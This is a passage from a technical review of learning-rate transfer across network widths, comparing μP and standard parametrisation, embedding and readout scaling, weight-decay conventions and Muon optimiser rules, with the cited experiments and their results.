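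A similar caution applies to the embedding layer, because the experiment changes the size of the embedding rate as well as its exponent. As Kalra and Barkeshli define the two schemes, the embedding and hidden rates are equal in SP, while in μP the embedding rate is n times the hidden one, a factor of 128 in the narrowest network and 2,048 in the widest. A rate 128 times the hidden one at every width might also have removed some of the instability, but it was not among the 16 combinations.

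Everett and colleagues had found that a much smaller ratio, about 4.7, worked best for SP at width 1,024. The two figures are hard to compare because Everett and colleagues started their embeddings at a size of only 0.01, and even a small step changes such small weights considerably.

Kalra and Barkeshli calculate that models that use one matrix for both the embedding and the readout need μP's output multiplier of 1/n as well as a faster embedding rate, because without the multiplier their initial logits would grow like √n.

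### Why a slow embedding layer makes training unstable

A layer that learns too slowly can destabilise training, partly because a single base rate controls all layers. Raising the base rate so that the embeddings learn enough also raises the hidden layers' rate, which brings those layers closer to instability. In SP, low rates gave stable training but a worse final loss, and the instabilities appeared near the best rate.

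This can't be the whole explanation, because speeding up only the embedding layer also helped. Kalra and Barkeshli trained SP networks and switched only the embedding layer to μP's rate partway through. When they switched early, the instabilities disappeared and the final loss improved. In the reverse experiment, they slowed down the embedding layer of a μP network. Training slowed sharply. The network later made up much of the difference, but its final loss was still 0.1 to 0.2 higher, and the gap was larger when they switched earlier.

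Freezing the embeddings at their random initial values made μP networks unstable and much worse, especially at small widths. Wide SP networks performed about the same with frozen embeddings as with trainable ones, which suggests that their trainable embeddings had learned little of use.

In the experiments, later layers don't fully compensate for poor embeddings, although in principle they could, since they can transform even random token vectors into useful ones. Kalra and Barkeshli suggest that the first layer matters so much because no earlier layer can make up for its slow learning. It remains unclear why this leads to sudden jumps in the loss and not just to a higher loss.

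The embedding learning rate matters more than the initial readout weights because the embedding layer's output changes only when its own weights change, so a wrong exponent for that rate has a direct effect. The final output changes through the change in the readout weights, the change in the activations, and the product of the two. The initial readout weights affect only the second of these, by an amount that depends on how closely the change in activations aligns with them.

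Learning-rate warm-up, which raises the rate gradually at the start of training, also helps. Larger initial readout weights make the loss surface more sharply curved at first, and warm-up moves the network into flatter regions before the rate reaches its peak. Kalra and Barkeshli used a warm-up of 20% of training. In μP, warm-ups of 1–5% gave curves too noisy to identify the best rate reliably, and the curves became noticeably smoother at 10%.

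### Weight decay and longer training

Weight decay improved some of the three measures and worsened others. With a fixed number of steps, a small amount reduced the fit error for μP and for SP with the faster embedding layer, but larger amounts increased it again. For ordinary SP, the fit error fell steadily with more weight decay but stayed above that of the stable networks. κ showed no clear trend. The loss penalty grew from about 0.01 to about 1 at the strongest setting, so a model can have a very regular loss curve and still be much worse.

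Kalra and Barkeshli repeated the experiments with 20 tokens per parameter, so wider networks trained for longer. For most parametrisations, the loss penalty nearly vanished. Without weight decay, κ was mostly negative, but it rose towards zero as weight decay increased, and μP's best learning rate drifted downwards with width. They kept the decay per step the same at every width, a convention that assumes a fixed number of steps.

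All these results come from one dataset, one random seed per setting and models of a fixed depth. The conclusion about the embedding layer is still fairly secure, because giving that layer the higher learning rate stabilises SP and giving it the lower one destabilises μP.

### How the embedding rate should scale

The experiments show that scaling the embedding learning rate as 1/n makes it too low, but they don't show that a constant rate is best. Kalra and Barkeshli tried only these two exponents, and Everett and colleagues didn't vary the embedding exponent when they used separate rates for SP.

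Hayou and Liu (2025), in *Optimal Embedding Learning Rate in LLMs*, argue for a value in between. The derivation of μP holds the vocabulary size fixed as the width n goes to infinity, but real language models usually have a vocabulary much larger than their width. Hayou and Liu analysed one training step of a linear network with only an embedding and a readout layer, using a simplified Adam that keeps only the sign of each gradient. A growing vocabulary changes how the weight updates line up with the activations they multiply. With a large vocabulary, the best ratio of the embedding rate to the hidden rate grows roughly like √n, whereas in μP it grows like n. If the hidden rate falls like 1/n, the embedding rate should fall like 1/√n.

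To check this, Hayou and Liu trained Transformers with a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens on WikiText-2, at widths from 256 to 4,096. They swept the learning rates and initial sizes of the embedding, hidden and readout layers separately. The best embedding rate fell with width, roughly as 1/√n. The readout layer generally did best with the same initial variance and learning rate as the hidden layers. This agrees with Everett and colleagues but contradicts μP, which uses smaller initial readout weights. They report that the √n ratio significantly improved a model with 1 billion parameters.

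The two rules for the embedding learning rate differ moderately in practice. If both give the same rate at width 256, the constant rate is four times as high at width 4,096 as the one that falls like 1/√n. An error of this size may not be visible in the loss, since Zhou and colleagues found that, in models up to 768 wide, tuning the learning rates of different parts separately had almost no benefit.

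### When the readout layer matters

Combining standard initial weights with μP's learning rates works well for language models, but it failed on images. Haas and colleagues trained MLPs this way on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and an artificial dataset, in a single pass through the data. With both SGD and Adam, the best base learning rate consistently fell as the networks widened. The wide networks performed better with a lower rate, but they didn't need one to avoid divergence, because the highest stable rate stayed the same.

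The larger initial readout weights are the likely cause, since this is the only difference from μP in an MLP. Suppose training changes each of the last hidden activations by 0.1, in the direction that its readout weight favours. With readout weights of size 1/√n, the output changes by

n × 0.1 × 1/√n = 0.1·√n

The change is 1.6 at width 256 and 12.8 at width 16,384. In μP with a base width of 256, the readout weights at width 16,384 are smaller by a further factor of 8, so the change is 1.6 at both widths.

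Haas and colleagues confirmed that the logits grew with width on CIFAR-10, even at moderate widths. Cross-entropy keeps the gradients bounded, which would explain why the highest stable learning rate didn't change. But a wide network now becomes confident in its predictions after smaller changes to its features, so it no longer trains like a narrow one. A lower learning rate would partly offset this, but they have not established that this is why the best rate falls.

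The same growth should eventually appear in language models. Haas and colleagues found that alignment in a GPT hardly depended on width, including for the initial readout weights. This contradicts the random-sign assumption behind the rule of Everett and colleagues, who had measured only the combined alignment of the current weights and activations. Their rule may therefore work in language models because cross-entropy tolerates growing logits, even though the reasoning behind it is wrong.

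It is unknown why language models tolerate this growth better than image classifiers. One difference is the number of outputs, which is 10 for CIFAR-10 and 32,000 or more for the language models. Everett and colleagues note that their vocabulary was larger than any of their widths, and that a theory in which the vocabulary grows might be more realistic.

The rule worked when Kalra and Barkeshli trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-100 with Adam, so image data alone can't explain the failure. Raising only the first layer's learning rate removed most of SP's drift, while shrinking only the initial readout weights had little effect. The two studies used different architectures and datasets, and neither tested which of these differences determines whether the readout layer matters.

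## Alignment during training and the part played by weight decay

μP lowers the learning rate of hidden layers in proportion to 1/n, where n is the width, because it assumes that each update lines up with the inputs it multiplies. If this alignment fades during training, the rule lowers the rate too far. Three teams measured alignment in Transformers and disagree about whether it fades, partly because they measured different things. One team also found that in long runs, the learning rate transfers well only if weight decay cancels much of μP's effect.

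### Three measures of alignment

Everett and colleagues compared the size of a layer's output with the sizes of its weights W and inputs x, where size means the root mean square of the entries:

alignment exponent = log( size of Wx / (size of W × size of x) ) / log(fan-in)

As before, an exponent of ½ means random signs and 1 means full alignment. The team tracked the exponent in Transformers with 1.9 billion parameters and a width of 4,096, trained with Adam. It started at ½ in every layer because the weights were random. In the readout layer, it rose above 0.9 early in training under μP and the mean-field parametrisation, then fell back to moderate values. Under SP and the neural tangent parametrisation, it peaked between 0.7 and 0.8 in that layer. It never exceeded 0.8 in the layers that process each token separately. With 4,096 inputs, an exponent of 0.8 makes the output about 12 times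 as large as random signs would, compared with 64 times for full alignment.

Everett and colleagues attribute the early peak in alignment to μP's small initial readout weights, which the first updates outweigh. Each of these updates aligns well with the inputs, but the sum of many updates aligns less well. Their alignment measure includes the random initial weights, so it tests μP's assumption about the updates only indirectly.

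Haas and colleagues separated out the updates. They took the total change ΔW in a matrix since the start of training and divided its effect by the largest effect it could have on an input of that size:

size of ΔW·x / (spectral norm of ΔW × size of x)

Using this measure, they found that alignment in a GPT hardly depends on width. The ratio often fell during training, but by about the same amount at every width.

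Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay May Matter More Than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, looked only at the latest update. The team, from Amazon and the Swiss university EPFL, used the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries:

update alignment = |ΔW·X| / (|ΔW| × |X|)

Here X holds the inputs of a whole batch. The update alignment is 1 if every row of the update points along the inputs, and about 1/√n if the directions are unrelated. The same formula with W in place of ΔW gives the weight alignment. Under μP's assumptions, the update alignment doesn't depend on width and the weight alignment is about 1/√n, so their ratio should grow like √n.

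μP's alignment assumption held only briefly in Transformers modelled on Meta's Llama. The alignment ratio soon fell to about 1 at widths 128 and 2,048, and halfway through training it was close to 1 in every layer. Had the assumption continued to hold, the ratio would have been about 45 in most layers of the wide network and a quarter of that in the narrow one.

The choice of norm accounts for part of the disagreement. For an n × n matrix of independent random numbers and an unrelated input, alignment measured with the Frobenius norm is 1/√n, or about 0.03 at n = 1,024. Measured with the spectral norm, it is about ½ at any width, because the matrix stretches an unrelated input about half as much as the vector it stretches most. An update whose rows all point along the input has an alignment of 1 under both norms. Spectral alignment that stays constant as width grows could therefore come from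 either well-aligned or random updates.

This difference matters for Adam. If every entry of an update has size η, the update's spectral norm is ηn when all the rows point the same way, but only about 2η√n when the entries have random signs. The first case requires a learning rate proportional to 1/n and the second requires 1/√n. However, Haas and colleagues avoided the Frobenius norm because an accumulated update gradually spreads over more directions, which lowers its Frobenius alignment even if the inputs still lie along its strongest direction.

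The teams also looked at different time spans. Kosson and colleagues measured single steps, while Haas and colleagues measured the total change since initialisation. Kosson and colleagues suggest that this may explain the different conclusions. No team has applied all three measures to the same training run.

### AdamW's two kinds of weight decay

To see how a loss of alignment affects transfer, one needs to know how large the updates are relative to the weights, and in long runs this depends on weight decay. AdamW shrinks every weight slightly at each step, besides moving it as Adam does:

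w ← (1 − ηλ) · w − η · u

Here u is Adam's ratio of average gradient to typical gradient size, and λ sets the strength of the decay. The software library PyTorch uses this version. Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter, who introduced AdamW, multiplied the weights by 1 − λ instead, so that changing the peak learning rate does not affect the decay. In both versions, the decay still weakens as the schedule lowers the learning rate.

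The choice between standard and independent weight decay makes no difference for a single network, since one can convert the decay coefficient λ from one form to the other. It matters once μP divides the learning rate η by the width ratio m. Standard decay, which Yang and colleagues used, keeps λ the same, so the decay per step, ηλ, falls by a factor of m. Independent decay, which Kalra and Barkeshli used, multiplies λ by m and so preserves ηλ.

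Papers use different names for the two forms of weight decay. *GQA-μP* (2026) calls PyTorch's version "coupled" and the other "decoupled", and derives that the decoupled coefficient should not change with model size, which amounts to independent decay. Standard weight decay disturbed transfer in Lingle's runs.

### Where the weights settle

Weight decay and the updates push the size of the weights in opposite directions, and the two eventually balance. Let r be the root mean square of a matrix's weights. Suppose that u has a size of about 1 and is at right angles to the weights, so that squared lengths add:

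new r² = (1 − ηλ)² · r² + η²

Decay removes about 2ηλr² per step, and the update adds η². When the two are equal, r stops changing:

r² = η/(2λ)

relative update = η/r = √(2ηλ)

Once the weight size settles, it depends on η/λ, and the relative update depends on ηλ. The initial weights affect neither. They matter only until r² has moved most of the way to its final value, which takes on the order of 1/(2ηλ) steps.

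A gradient is exactly perpendicular to a layer's weights if a normalisation step directly follows the layer, because rescaling the weights then has no effect on the output. With momentum, or in layers without normalisation, updates are only approximately perpendicular. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023), an earlier paper by Kosson with Bettina Messmer and Martin Jaggi, divides training into a transient phase and an equilibrium phase on this basis. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) assumes only that updates late in training are independent of the weights, and applies the result to other optimisers.

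A lower learning rate η makes the weights settle at a smaller size, so the balance shifts when η follows a schedule. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) tested this with the Muon optimiser at width 1,024. With a constant λ, the weight size fell by roughly 60% from its peak. When λ fell together with the learning rate, which keeps η/λ constant, the weight size hardly changed. The formula matched the difference between the two cases. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) proposes the same correction for Adam.

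Now suppose a hidden layer has a learning rate of 0.008 and a λ of 0.1 at width 128, and μP enlarges the network to width 2,048, so m = 16:

| | Width 128 | Width 2,048, standard decay | Width 2,048, independent decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate η | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Coefficient λ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| Decay per step ηλ | 0.0008 | 0.00005 | 0.0008 |
| First full-rate update, relative to the initial weights | 9.1% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
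| Settled weight size | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| Settled relative update | 4% | 1% | 4% |

At the start of training, the relative update is four times smaller in the wide network under both standard and independent weight decay. Once the weights settle, it is still four times smaller under standard decay, but the difference disappears under independent decay.

To see which is right, Kosson and colleagues wrote the relative change in a layer's output as a product:

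|ΔY| / |Y| = alignment ratio × |ΔW| / |W|

If the alignment ratio grows like √n, as μP assumes, the relative update has to fall like 1/√n, a factor of four here. Standard decay maintains this scaling throughout training, while independent decay eventually overrides it. But if the alignment ratio is about 1 at every width, standard decay makes the wide network's features change four times too slowly.

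### Why large batches weaken alignment

Kosson and colleagues trace the loss of alignment to batches that contain many more examples than the layer has inputs. Take one unit with n inputs and an SGD step on B examples. Let x_b be the input vector of example b, and g_b the rate at which the loss rises with the unit's output on it. After the step, the unit's output on example i has changed by

−(η/B) · [ g_i · |x_i|² + sum over all other examples b of g_b · (x_b · x_i) ]

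The first term is the example's effect on itself and has size n. If the inputs are unrelated, each of the other terms has size √n and a random sign, and B of them add up to about √(Bn). The other examples therefore contribute √(B/n) times as much as the example itself.

With one example per batch, the update's effect on that example comes only from the example itself, so the update is fully aligned. In a Transformer every token counts as an example, and the Llama-style networks had 1,048,576 tokens per batch. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, the other tokens then have about 23 times as much effect as the token itself. This reduces the update's alignment to about 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs, which is the same as for random weights.

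Early in training the picture is different, because the examples' gradients largely agree. Let φ be the squared size of the average gradient divided by the average squared deviation of single gradients from it. In a simple random model, Kosson and colleagues find

update alignment ≈ √( 1/n + 1/B + φ/(1 + φ) )

While φ is much larger than 1/n, the alignment hardly depends on width. As the network learns what the examples have in common, the remaining gradients agree less and φ falls. The formula gives these values for a batch of 1,048,576, if the weight alignment stays at 1/√n:

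| φ | Update alignment, n = 128 | Update alignment, n = 2,048 | Alignment ratio, n = 128 | Alignment ratio, n = 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 3.6 | 13.7 |
| 0.0001 | 0.089 | 0.024 | 1.0 | 1.1 |

In the first row, the alignment ratio is almost four times as large in the wide network, as μP assumes. In the second row, it is about 1 in both networks.

The model uses SGD and random inputs, so it explains how alignment can be lost but can't predict when that happens in a real network. It doesn't contradict the theorems behind μP, which assume a fixed batch size as width goes to infinity. The alignment ratio also fell to about 1 in networks trained without weight decay, so weight decay isn't the cause of the loss of alignment.

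### Sweeps with and without independent decay

The Llama-style networks had 20 blocks, widths from 128 to 2,048 and up to 1 billion parameters. Each trained for 20,000 steps on about 21 billion tokens of web text, with λ = 0.1 at width 128. Kosson and colleagues used standard initial weights with μP's learning rates. They swept only the rate of the hidden and readout layers, and kept the rates of the other weights at values tuned at width 128. The table gives the lowest validation loss, with the best base learning rate in brackets:

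| Width | Independent decay | Standard decay | No decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 4.030 (0.008) | 4.032 (0.008) | 4.037 (0.016) |
| 256 | 3.607 (0.008) | 3.597 (0.016) | 3.634 (0.032) |
| 512 | 3.263 (0.016) | 3.258 (0.032) | 3.283 (0.064) |
| 1,024 | 2.991 (0.008) | 2.989 (0.032) | 3.012 (0.064) |
| 2,048 | 2.801 (0.008) | 2.798 (0.064) | 2.815 (0.064) |

With independent weight decay, the best learning rate was the same at four of the five widths. With standard weight decay, it rose eightfold as width increased, so a rate copied from width 128 would have been far too low for the wide network. This would be expected if the wide network's features changed too slowly at the copied rate. Its relative update would settle at 1% at that rate, but settles at about 2.8% at its best rate, much closer to the narrow network's 4%.

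The advantage of independent decay is that the large network doesn't need retuning. Standard decay, once retuned, reached a slightly lower loss at every width except the smallest.

Measurements inside the networks support this explanation. At the same base learning rate, the relative change in a layer's output was similar at widths 128 and 2,048 under independent weight decay, but much smaller in the wider network under standard weight decay. This was true of nearly every layer the team examined in the first and last blocks, with the main exception being the attention output matrix in the first block.

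Without weight decay, the best rate rose fourfold and then stayed the same from width 512 upwards. In that case the weights keep growing, and after t steps at a constant rate the relative update is

η / √(r₀² + tη²)

where r₀ is the initial weight size. Once the accumulated updates outweigh the initial weights, this is about 1/√t, or 1% after 10,000 steps, whatever the learning rate. The relative updates of narrow and wide networks therefore become similar without any decay. This may be why Everett and colleagues saw good transfer in runs that used none.

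In a further experiment, Kosson and colleagues replaced Adam and weight decay with a variant of the Lion optimiser that rescales the weights to their initial size after every step, so the learning rate directly sets the size of each update relative to the weights. They applied no correction for width. In runs of 100 steps, the best learning rate fell clearly as the network widened, much as μP predicts. In runs of 1,000 and 20,000 steps, it hardly changed. This is the most direct evidence that μP's scaling suits only the start of training. However, the widest network unexpectedly did not perform best in the 100-step runs.

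### μP as a hidden warm-up

μP's lower learning rates make relative updates smaller early in training but do not change the size they settle at. A wide network that copies the narrow network's settings has learning rate η and decay coefficient λ, while one using μP with independent decay has η/m and mλ. The product is ηλ in both cases, so both networks settle at the same relative update, as networks of every width should. The first update is m times smaller under μP, but this reduction fades as the weights approach their settled size. Kosson and colleagues (ICLR 2026) conclude that μP mainly acts as an extra learning-rate warm-up.

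In their simplified model, if the copied settings start the weights at their settled size, μP's relative update after t steps is smaller by the factor

1 / √( 1 + (m² − 1) · (1 − ηλ)^(2t) )

With m = 16 and ηλ = 0.0008, this starts at 1/16 and reaches ½ after about 2,800 steps. In the Llama-style networks it rose faster than the model predicts, probably because successive gradients are correlated.

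This reading implies that an explicit warm-up could replace μP's learning rates. To test it, Kosson and colleagues gave every width the same learning rate and varied the warm-up. One version raised the rate in a straight line over the first 10% of training, another over the first 50%. Two more versions multiplied the 10% schedule by a factor that starts at 1/m and rises to 1, either following the formula above ("decay-away") or growing exponentially over half of training. These are the lowest training losses, again with the best base rate in brackets:

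| | Width 128 | Width 512 | Width 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| μP's rates, independent decay, 10% warm-up | 3.947 (0.008) | 3.232 (0.008) | 2.792 (0.008) |
| Same rate at all widths, 10% warm-up | 3.955 (0.008) | 3.237 (0.004) | 2.785 (0.004) |
| Same rate, 50% warm-up | 3.955 (0.016) | 3.252 (0.004) | 2.808 (0.004) |
| Same rate, decay-away warm-up | 3.953 (0.008) | 3.239 (0.008) | 2.800 (0.008) |
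| Same rate, exponential warm-up | 3.953 (0.008) | 3.245 (0.008) | 2.808 (0.008) |

A longer linear warm-up did not help, perhaps because it raises the learning rate too quickly in the first steps, before the alignment ratio has fallen. Both extra warm-ups restored transfer, but they were only a partial substitute for μP, because the networks were less stable at high learning rates and had slightly higher losses at larger widths than with μP.

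The plain 10% warm-up did surprisingly well. Its best learning rate only halved over a sixteenfold increase in width, and it gave the lowest loss of all at width 2,048. In Lingle's sweeps of a conventional Transformer, the best rate fell by a factor of 16 between the same two widths. The experiments differ in many ways, including that Kosson and colleagues kept the rates of the embedding layer and normalisation weights fixed while they swept the others.

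They also checked how much the warm-up effect influences the final result. At width 2,048 they raised λ and lowered η, or did the reverse, while keeping ηλ constant. The loss changed much less than when they changed the product, although training became unstable at the highest learning rates, where the first updates are largest.

The team repeated the main experiments on 50-layer ResNets, from a quarter of the usual width to four times it, trained for 100 passes through ImageNet. The alignment ratio again stopped depending on width soon after training began, and independent decay again transferred better than standard decay. But neither convention transferred as well as it had in the language models. With independent decay, the best learning rate for training loss fell as the network widened, while the best rate for validation loss rose. A high learning rate apparently also reduces overfitting,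 and this effect interferes with transfer.

The ResNets did not need μP's hidden warm-up. With the same learning rate at every width and a warm-up of only 1% of training, they trained as stably as with μP and the learning rate transferred about as well, though μP's accuracy was slightly higher.

### Averaging over past updates

Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay as you scale model and dataset*, had already recommended raising λ in proportion to width, for a different reason. One can rewrite an AdamW step as

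w ← (1 − ηλ) · w + ηλ · (−u/λ)

The weights are a moving average of past values of −u/λ. More recent steps count more, and the average reaches back over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. Wang and Aitchison proposed that the best averaging time, measured in passes through the data, stays about the same as a network grows.

In the example with m = 16, the narrow network averages over about 1,250 steps. With standard decay, the wide network averages over 20,000 steps, the length of the whole training run in the Llama experiments. Independent decay brings the wide network's averaging period back to 1,250 steps.

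They tested the idea by training eight-layer GPTs with widths of 256, 512 and 1,024 for 250,000 steps. With μP's learning rates, the best weight decay λ rose with width, while the best averaging time stayed about the same. They also swept the learning rate of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and on part of ImageNet. The best base learning rate differed greatly between widths when λ was fixed, but varied far less when λ grew in proportion to width.

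They also proved that if rescaling all the weights doesn't change a network's output, only two quantities matter, the averaging time and the first learning rate relative to the size of the initial weights. Two AdamW runs that have the same values for both go through the same sequence of functions, provided that ε is scaled to match.

Kosson and colleagues object that Wang and Aitchison give no formal reason why the averaging time should stay constant. They add that a training run is more than an average of updates, because each update depends on earlier ones. If it were just an average, one could compute all the updates at the start and take a single step.

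Sweeps like those in the table can't distinguish between the two explanations. The settled relative update is √(2/T), where T is the averaging time, so keeping one constant keeps the other constant too. The measurements of alignment favour the explanation based on feature change, since they give an independent reason to want equal relative updates. They also explain why the best rate depends on width in a run of 100 steps but not in a longer one.

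### Later tests and rules in between

Weight decay can't matter much if training ends before the weights settle. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) reports early signs of transfer with independent weight decay. But in runs of 2,000 steps on a billion tokens, weight decay gave no significant benefit over training without it, so the main experiments didn't use it.

Kalra and Barkeshli tested directly whether transfer needs weight decay. The learning rate transferred reliably without weight decay in an SP network that used a higher learning rate for the embedding layer and μP's attention divisor. Weight decay also did not fix the instability of SP with a higher learning rate for LayerNorm.

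This limits the claim that weight decay is central, but the two sets of results are compatible. Kosson and colleagues kept the embedding layer's learning rate constant across widths in all their main comparisons, so every network already had the setting that Kalra and Barkeshli consider most important. Kosson and colleagues' explanation is also consistent with some transfer without weight decay, since growing weights make the relative updates similar.

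A more specific disagreement concerns how strongly λ should grow with width. Under independent decay, a network 16 times as wide ends up with weights 1/16 the size. Its outputs keep their size only if the weights are fully aligned with the inputs. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, measured the spectral norm of settled weight matrices in Llama-style models and found that it grows roughly as

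√(η/λ) · n^0.75

The exponent is ¾, halfway between ½ for random weights and 1 for weights that all reinforce each other. With μP's learning rate, η ∝ 1/n, the spectral norm stays constant if the weight decay λ grows like √n. For a network 16 times wider (m = 16), λ is therefore multiplied by 4 instead of 16. Fan and colleagues report that the best learning rate and the best λ both transfer across widths under this scaling.

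It is unclear how much the size of the outputs matters, because a network can correct it. In the Llama-style networks that Kosson and colleagues studied, the trainable normalisation weights compensated almost perfectly for changes in the size of the query weights, but they could not do this for the output of the attention block, whose size still depended on weight decay.

Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026), in *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, arrived at a similar compromise without weight decay. They studied nGPT, a Transformer that rescales the rows or columns of its weight matrices to a fixed length before every step. Its best learning rate did not transfer across widths. After measuring partial alignment, they scaled the learning rate of the hidden and readout layers with width n as n^(−3/4), which lies between the 1/n scaling for full alignment and the 1/√n scaling for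 no alignment. In runs of 80,000 steps on about 21 billion tokens, the best rate then stayed almost exactly the same across widths, and transfer was somewhat better than with μP's exponents.

One can compare all these rules by how they change the settled relative update of a hidden layer when the network becomes 16 times as wide:

| Rule | Relative update at 16 times the width |
|---|---|
| μP's rates with standard decay | 0.25 times |
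| μP's rates with λ growing like √n (Fan and colleagues) | 0.5 times |
| Normalised weights, rate falling like n^(−3/4) (Shigida and colleagues) | 0.5 times |
| Best rates found under standard decay (Kosson and colleagues) | 0.7 times |
| μP's rates with independent decay | 1 time |

μP's original prescription is at one end, and the rates that Kosson and colleagues found best under standard decay suggest that it reduces the updates too much. The remaining rules differ by a factor of two at most. If the batch-size argument is right, no single factor need hold everywhere, since alignment depends on the batch size and on how far the examples' gradients still agree.

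## Controlling the size of each matrix update directly

Adam's 1/n rule for hidden layers depends on how closely updates align with the layer's inputs, and this alignment changes during training. Another way to get transfer is to fix the size of each matrix's update directly, and sometimes the size of its weights too. The learning rate then needs little or no correction for width in most layers.

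### The spectral condition

Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, give one rule for the right size. The spectral norm of every weight matrix, and of every update to it, should scale as

√(fan-out / fan-in)

A vector of k entries of size 1 has length √k, so a layer that receives fan-in entries of size 1 and produces fan-out entries of size 1 has to stretch its input by √(fan-out/fan-in). This factor is 1 for a hidden n × n matrix. In a Transformer of width 256 with an inner layer of 1,024 units, it is 2 for the matrix that maps into the inner layer and ½ for the matrix that maps back.

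To see what the condition achieves, suppose that a training step changes a matrix by ΔW and its input h by Δh. The output changes by

ΔW·h + W·Δh + ΔW·Δh

If the layer below is scaled correctly, h and Δh both have length about √fan-in. Neither W nor ΔW can stretch them by more than about √(fan-out/fan-in), so each of the three terms has length at most about √fan-out. The entries of the change are then at most Θ(1), and the same argument applies to the next layer.

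This is only an upper limit, since a matrix may stretch a given vector much less than its norm allows. But an SGD update from a single example is the product of two vectors, one of which is h. The update therefore stretches vectors in the direction of h the most, so the term ΔW·h reaches the limit. For larger batches and later steps, Yang, Simon and Bernstein assume that the contributions don't cancel and that the batch size stays fixed as the width grows. They also prove that training blows up in wide networks if any of the norms grows faster than the condition allows.

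μP's rules follow from the condition. Take an Adam update to an n × n matrix in which every entry is η or −η and every row has the same pattern of signs, or its exact opposite. An input with that pattern and entries of size 1 has length √n. It produces n outputs of size ηn, with a total length of ηn·√n, so the update's spectral norm is ηn. The condition requires this to be Θ(1), which gives η ∝ 1/n.

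For a readout layer with k outputs, the same update has norm η√(kn). Setting this equal to √(k/n) again gives η = 1/n. The same scaling condition determines the size of the initial weights. Random n × n weights of size σ have a spectral norm of about 2σ√n, so σ must be proportional to 1/√n to keep this constant as n grows. The readout's norm is about σ√n and must shrink like 1/√n, so its σ must be proportional to 1/n.

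The 1/n rule assumes that the rows of Adam's updates line up instead of having random signs, which the condition doesn't guarantee. Yang, Simon and Bernstein measured how many directions an update effectively uses in MLPs of width 300 on CIFAR-10. The number stayed below 10 out of a possible 300, even with large batches. This supports 1/n for those networks, but Kosson and colleagues found much weaker alignment in Transformers with a million tokens per batch.

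Dividing each update by its spectral norm would remove the need to guess. Computing that norm exactly at every step is expensive, however.

### How Muon equalises an update

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, controls the norm in a cheaper way. Every matrix stretches a set of perpendicular directions by separate factors, its singular values, and the largest of these is the spectral norm. Muon takes a running sum of recent gradients, keeps its directions and sets all the singular values to about 1. The result O is nearly orthogonal, which means that a square O rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. The step is

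W ← W − η · O

For a square matrix, alignment no longer affects how much a single step changes the output. O preserves the length of every input, so the output changes by η times that length, whatever the input's direction. Over many steps, the total change still depends on how similar successive updates are.

Magakyan, Parrilo and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon*, explain how the algorithm approximates O. It first divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm, which brings all singular values between 0 and 1. It then applies a polynomial several times, in the standard example

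p(x) = 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵

Matrix multiplications do this to all singular values at once, without calculating them individually. Over five rounds, a singular value of 0.1 rises to 0.20, 0.39, 0.69, 0.97 and then 1.00. A value of 0.003 reaches only about 0.1 in the same five rounds, so the weakest directions stay weak.

This matters for transfer because more directions fall into the weak range as models grow. In GPT-2-style models with 77 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the singular values settled at lower levels in larger models. A tenfold increase in model size lowered them by a factor of about 1.8 in most layers but by up to 9 in some late ones. With a fixed number of rounds, a large target may therefore receive a less even update than its proxy. Magakyan and colleagues found little harm as long as the strongest half of the directions reached full strength. Keeping only the strongest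 tenth made training about 50% less data-efficient. DeepSeek-V4, one of several recent large models trained with Muon, uses ten rounds.

### Why published rules for Muon differ

For a hidden n × n matrix, the update ηO has spectral norm η. The condition requires this norm to stay constant, so the learning rate should not change with width. The update to a rectangular matrix also needs the factor √(fan-out/fan-in). *Extending μP* (2026) notes that the first implementation of Muon lacked this factor and that later ones include it. In hidden layers the omission doesn't affect the width rule, because fan-in and fan-out grow in proportion.

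A widely used version from the developers of the Kimi models instead multiplies O by 0.2·√max(fan-in, fan-out). The entries of O have size 1/√n, so this scales them to 0.2. That is close to the size of Adam's updates, so engineers can reuse learning rates tuned for Adam. But the update's spectral norm becomes 0.2·η√n, which grows with width. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the rule η ∝ 1/√n, which keeps the norm constant.

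Suppose a learning rate of 0.01 works for the Kimi version at width 256, where the built-in factor is 3.2. At width 4,096 the factor is 12.8:

| Version and rule | η at width 256 | η at width 4,096 | Norm of update, 256 | Norm of update, 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Muon, constant | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Kimi version, 1/√n | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Kimi version, constant | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.032 | 0.128 |
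| Kimi version, 1/n | 0.01 | 0.000625 | 0.032 | 0.008 |

The first two rows describe the same training, although one rule is constant and the other is 1/√n. The last row shows the result of using μP's learning rate for Adam in the Kimi version. *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026) follows this reasoning and arrives at an update that shrinks like 1/√n, so there is a real disagreement as well as a difference in notation. The paper calls the question unsettled and suggests that the two scalings suit different stages of training.

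### Transfer tests with Muon

Experiments by Zheng and colleagues favour a constant norm. They trained GPT-2-style models at widths up to 4,096 on 300 million tokens, with the Kimi version for hidden matrices and AdamW for everything else. When the learning rate stayed the same at every width, as in the third row of the table, the best base rate shifted substantially. With the 1/√n rule and μP's treatment of the other layers, it shifted only slightly. The runs were short, so they provide little evidence about whether the regime changes late in training.

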